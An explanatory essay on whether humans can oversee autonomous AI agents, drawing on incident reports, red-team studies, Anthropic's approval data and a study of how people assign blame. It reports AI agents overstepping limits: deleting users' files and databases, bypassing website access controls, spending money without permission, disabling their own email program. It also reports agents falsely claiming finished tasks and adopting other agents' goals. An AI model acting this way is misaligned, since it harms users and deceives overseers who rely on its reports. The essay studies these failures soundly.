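Anyone who read the eighth server's code on July 31 could have predicted what it would do the next day. The script that deleted the photographs from 2019 was also predictable from its code, where the mistake is visible in a single line. Version 4, the language model that runs its own commands, can also fail in ways that can't be found by reading its code, because the model generates its plan while it runs.

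An incident similar to the disk example happened in July 2026. According to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an OpenAI model deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent because of how it interpreted its instructions and permissions. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence about the details.

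By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaviour that it found in its own agents, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one case, an agent got past a website's access controls to download data. In another, an agent spent money without permission. Both agents had written in their reasoning that the action might not be allowed or ethical before taking it.

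OpenAI often took a long time to notice. All four cases it added that week were from June, but it had learned of three of them only in August or September. Knight's staff saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened, because millions of unwanted trades are obviously a mistake. One improper download among thousands of proper ones is much harder to spot. OpenAI's automated grader checked the results of the agent that downloaded the data, but it didn't consistently flag the agent's actions as a problem.

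In July 2026, OpenAI agents were involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI called the attack evidence that, without proper safeguards, agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour, including persisting with tasks that seemed impossible and adopting goals from other agents. A fixed script can't do either of these. If a nightly cron command fails because a folder is locked, cron will run the same command the next night without trying to unlock the folder.

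We can't tell from these cases how often agents misbehave, because the public record depends on what companies look for and decide to publish. A company that discloses nothing would appear to have had no incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, searched public documents for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and found 24 incidents described in enough detail to use. Anthropic had published 21 of them and OpenAI the other three.

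### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) describes a deliberate search for failures in six AI agents. The agents were set up with OpenClaw, a program that keeps a language model running with access to email and files. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran day and night on its own isolated virtual machine and could run any command, send messages to people and other agents, and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and also tried to trick them.

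The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information, ran destructive commands, and got into loops that used up computing resources. One agent was supposed to protect a secret in an email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone. In five other cases the agents behaved well, for example by refusing to help forge an email's sender.

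Several agents also reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. This matters most when nobody checks each step, because the agent's report may then be the owner's only evidence. If Version 4 reports in the morning that it has compressed the recordings, its owner should check the free space before believing it.

The study doesn't measure how common these failures are. The participants were trying to cause them, and the researchers point out that one example is often enough to demonstrate a weakness.

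The agents were also less independent than they may sound. OpenClaw lets them act without a message from a person, either through a "heartbeat" that prompts them every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, or through scheduled "cron" jobs that start at set times. An agent could use either to work towards a goal for days, but the agents very rarely did. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software during the study may be part of the reason, but the researchers did not see more initiative after fixing them.

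The failures therefore came from agents that seldom did anything unprompted but could do a lot once somebody sent them a message. Agents with more initiative would have more opportunities to cause harm. The researchers had a different reason for putting the agents only at level 2 for autonomy: the agents couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them. An agent that could tell might have asked its owner for help instead of disabling its email program.

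### How often people let agents run

Many people who use coding agents have already stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The default at the time was to ask before each action, so these users had chosen to change it. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so a second model now reviews actions unless the user picks another setting.

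In half of its turns, Claude Code worked on its own for less than about 45 seconds before finishing, asking a question, or being interrupted by the user. The longest turns grew, though, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic took this as a sign that they had switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave the increase less weight, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among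 the five reasons Anthropic lists, so the interruptions may show that people were paying attention to the work, but not that they were watching for harm.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, seemed irreversible. But Claude itself made these judgements from limited context, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anybody reviewed the work later.

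Humans were also less involved in complex tasks, which are harder to check. They were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

### How much an approving person catches

Removing human approval would matter more if approval worked well. Anthropic tested it by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command.

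The testers also paid less attention as the prompts added up. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Version 3 would reach 50 prompts during one long job.

The same commands also went through auto mode, which blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's figures make it possible to work out how much the two kinds of review overlapped:

| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of commands |
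|---|---|
| Both auto mode and the tester | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 937 commands. If a human approver had also reviewed every command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more.

The testers may have been less careful than a real owner because they weren't risking their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But real users also approve nearly every prompt, which is consistent with people clicking without reading. Anthropic found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode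 and may have used the two modes for different work.

People review an agent's work better when they have something meaningful to judge, such as a whole plan. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. It is easy to object to a plan to free 40 gigabytes by deleting recordings, but the separate commands that carry it out may look harmless, especially to someone reading the thirtieth one.

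Some commands can't be checked by reading the prompt at all. Suppose Version 3 writes a program called `cleanup.py` and then asks for permission to run it. The prompt might contain only this:

```
python cleanup.py
```

The owner would have to open the file and understand it to know what they were approving. Many users go further and tell Claude Code to run any Python program without asking. Anthropic regards such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing every command, since a Python program can do nearly anything. Armstrong had the same worry about plans from a superintelligent tool, which people would have to accept on trust because they couldn't follow the steps. The same can happen with an ordinary tool when the script is long and the user is busy.

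### Whether the check is worth its cost

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Such a system could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, though how the benefits compare with the risks depends on the task and on what the people actually do.

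To reach this conclusion, they collected claims about agents from companies, surveys and news reports, then considered how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. One of their main arguments is that errors build on each other. A person can ignore a mistake in a single answer, but if the model uses that mistake to pick a tool, and the tool's result to plan its next step, the final outcome may be far from what anyone wanted. People may also come to trust a system too much and miss these errors.

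They accept that autonomy has benefits, since an agent that needs less guidance can save people more work. Their claim that risk rises with autonomy is based on reasoning, not measurement, and it doesn't show how steeply risk rises or whether a particular kind of human control reduces it. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a person who approves every command may reduce the risk very little.

The recommendation also leaves open what counts as a limit. Coding agents write and run new code, which puts them at the highest level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. But a coding agent that runs in a sandbox with no access to its owner's files is still working within limits set in advance, even if nobody approves its commands. The recommendation is therefore easier to follow than the paper's title suggests, because it rules out agents with unlimited access but not every agent that runs unattended.

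Part of the case against approving each step is economic. As Gwern argued, a person in the loop slows everything down. Anthropic reports that its Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, though some of that difference may come from the kind of user who adopts auto mode early. Anthropic also argues that constant prompts make people less safe, because some users get tired of them and turn off all the checks. In February, it wrote that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving everything.

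Knight's staff could intervene, but it took them 45 minutes to do so. Being able to intervene helps only if people notice the problem, know what to switch off, and do it before the damage is permanent. A person who watches Version 4 delete a file that has no backup is too late to save it.

This is a good reason to ask for approval before irreversible actions and let the rest run without it. If 0.8% of an agent's actions were irreversible, a job with 1,000 actions would produce eight prompts, few enough that the owner might read them. A disk cleaner would produce more, because deleting things is much of its job, but a backup would make most deletions reversible. It's hard to know in advance which actions can't be undone. Emptying a cache usually does no harm, but a program may have kept its only copy of something there. Anthropic is promoting auto mode but still recommends that people review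 high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

### Who gets the blame

If an agent acts without approval and causes harm, people still have to decide who was responsible. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied how people make this judgment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

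In the main experiment, between 52 and 56 people read each of three versions. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking the accounts. In the second, the user asked it only to make money, and the AI chose hacking. In the third, the AI also chose the goal, because it had concluded that money would bring it influence.

| What the AI chose | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
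|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People shifted responsibility from the user to the AI when the AI chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change how much they saw it as the cause. This is a little surprising, since an AI that decides by itself to seek power sounds much more alarming than one that pursues an ordinary goal by bad means.

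The AI carried out the hacking in all three versions, so the ratings changed because of how much it had decided. By the same reasoning, people might blame the owner when Version 2 deletes the photographs, but blame the model when Version 4 does. No one in the hacking stories approved each step, though, so they don't show how people would judge an owner who clicked "approve" on a command without reading it, the situation Anthropic's testers were in.

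In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, and participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story mentioned the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and held the user, but not the AI, less responsible. When the story split the AI into a language model and an agentic component, they saw the agentic component as more of a cause than the model. That conflicts with the engineer's view that the model is the "brain" and the rest is replaceable, but it fits the idea that a model can't delete anything until somebody connects it to a computer.

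These are the intuitions of people in the UK and the US about an invented crime, and a court or regulator need not share them. In Knight's case, the rule required a broker to control the risks of its market access, including those from automated systems. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million and ordered it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.
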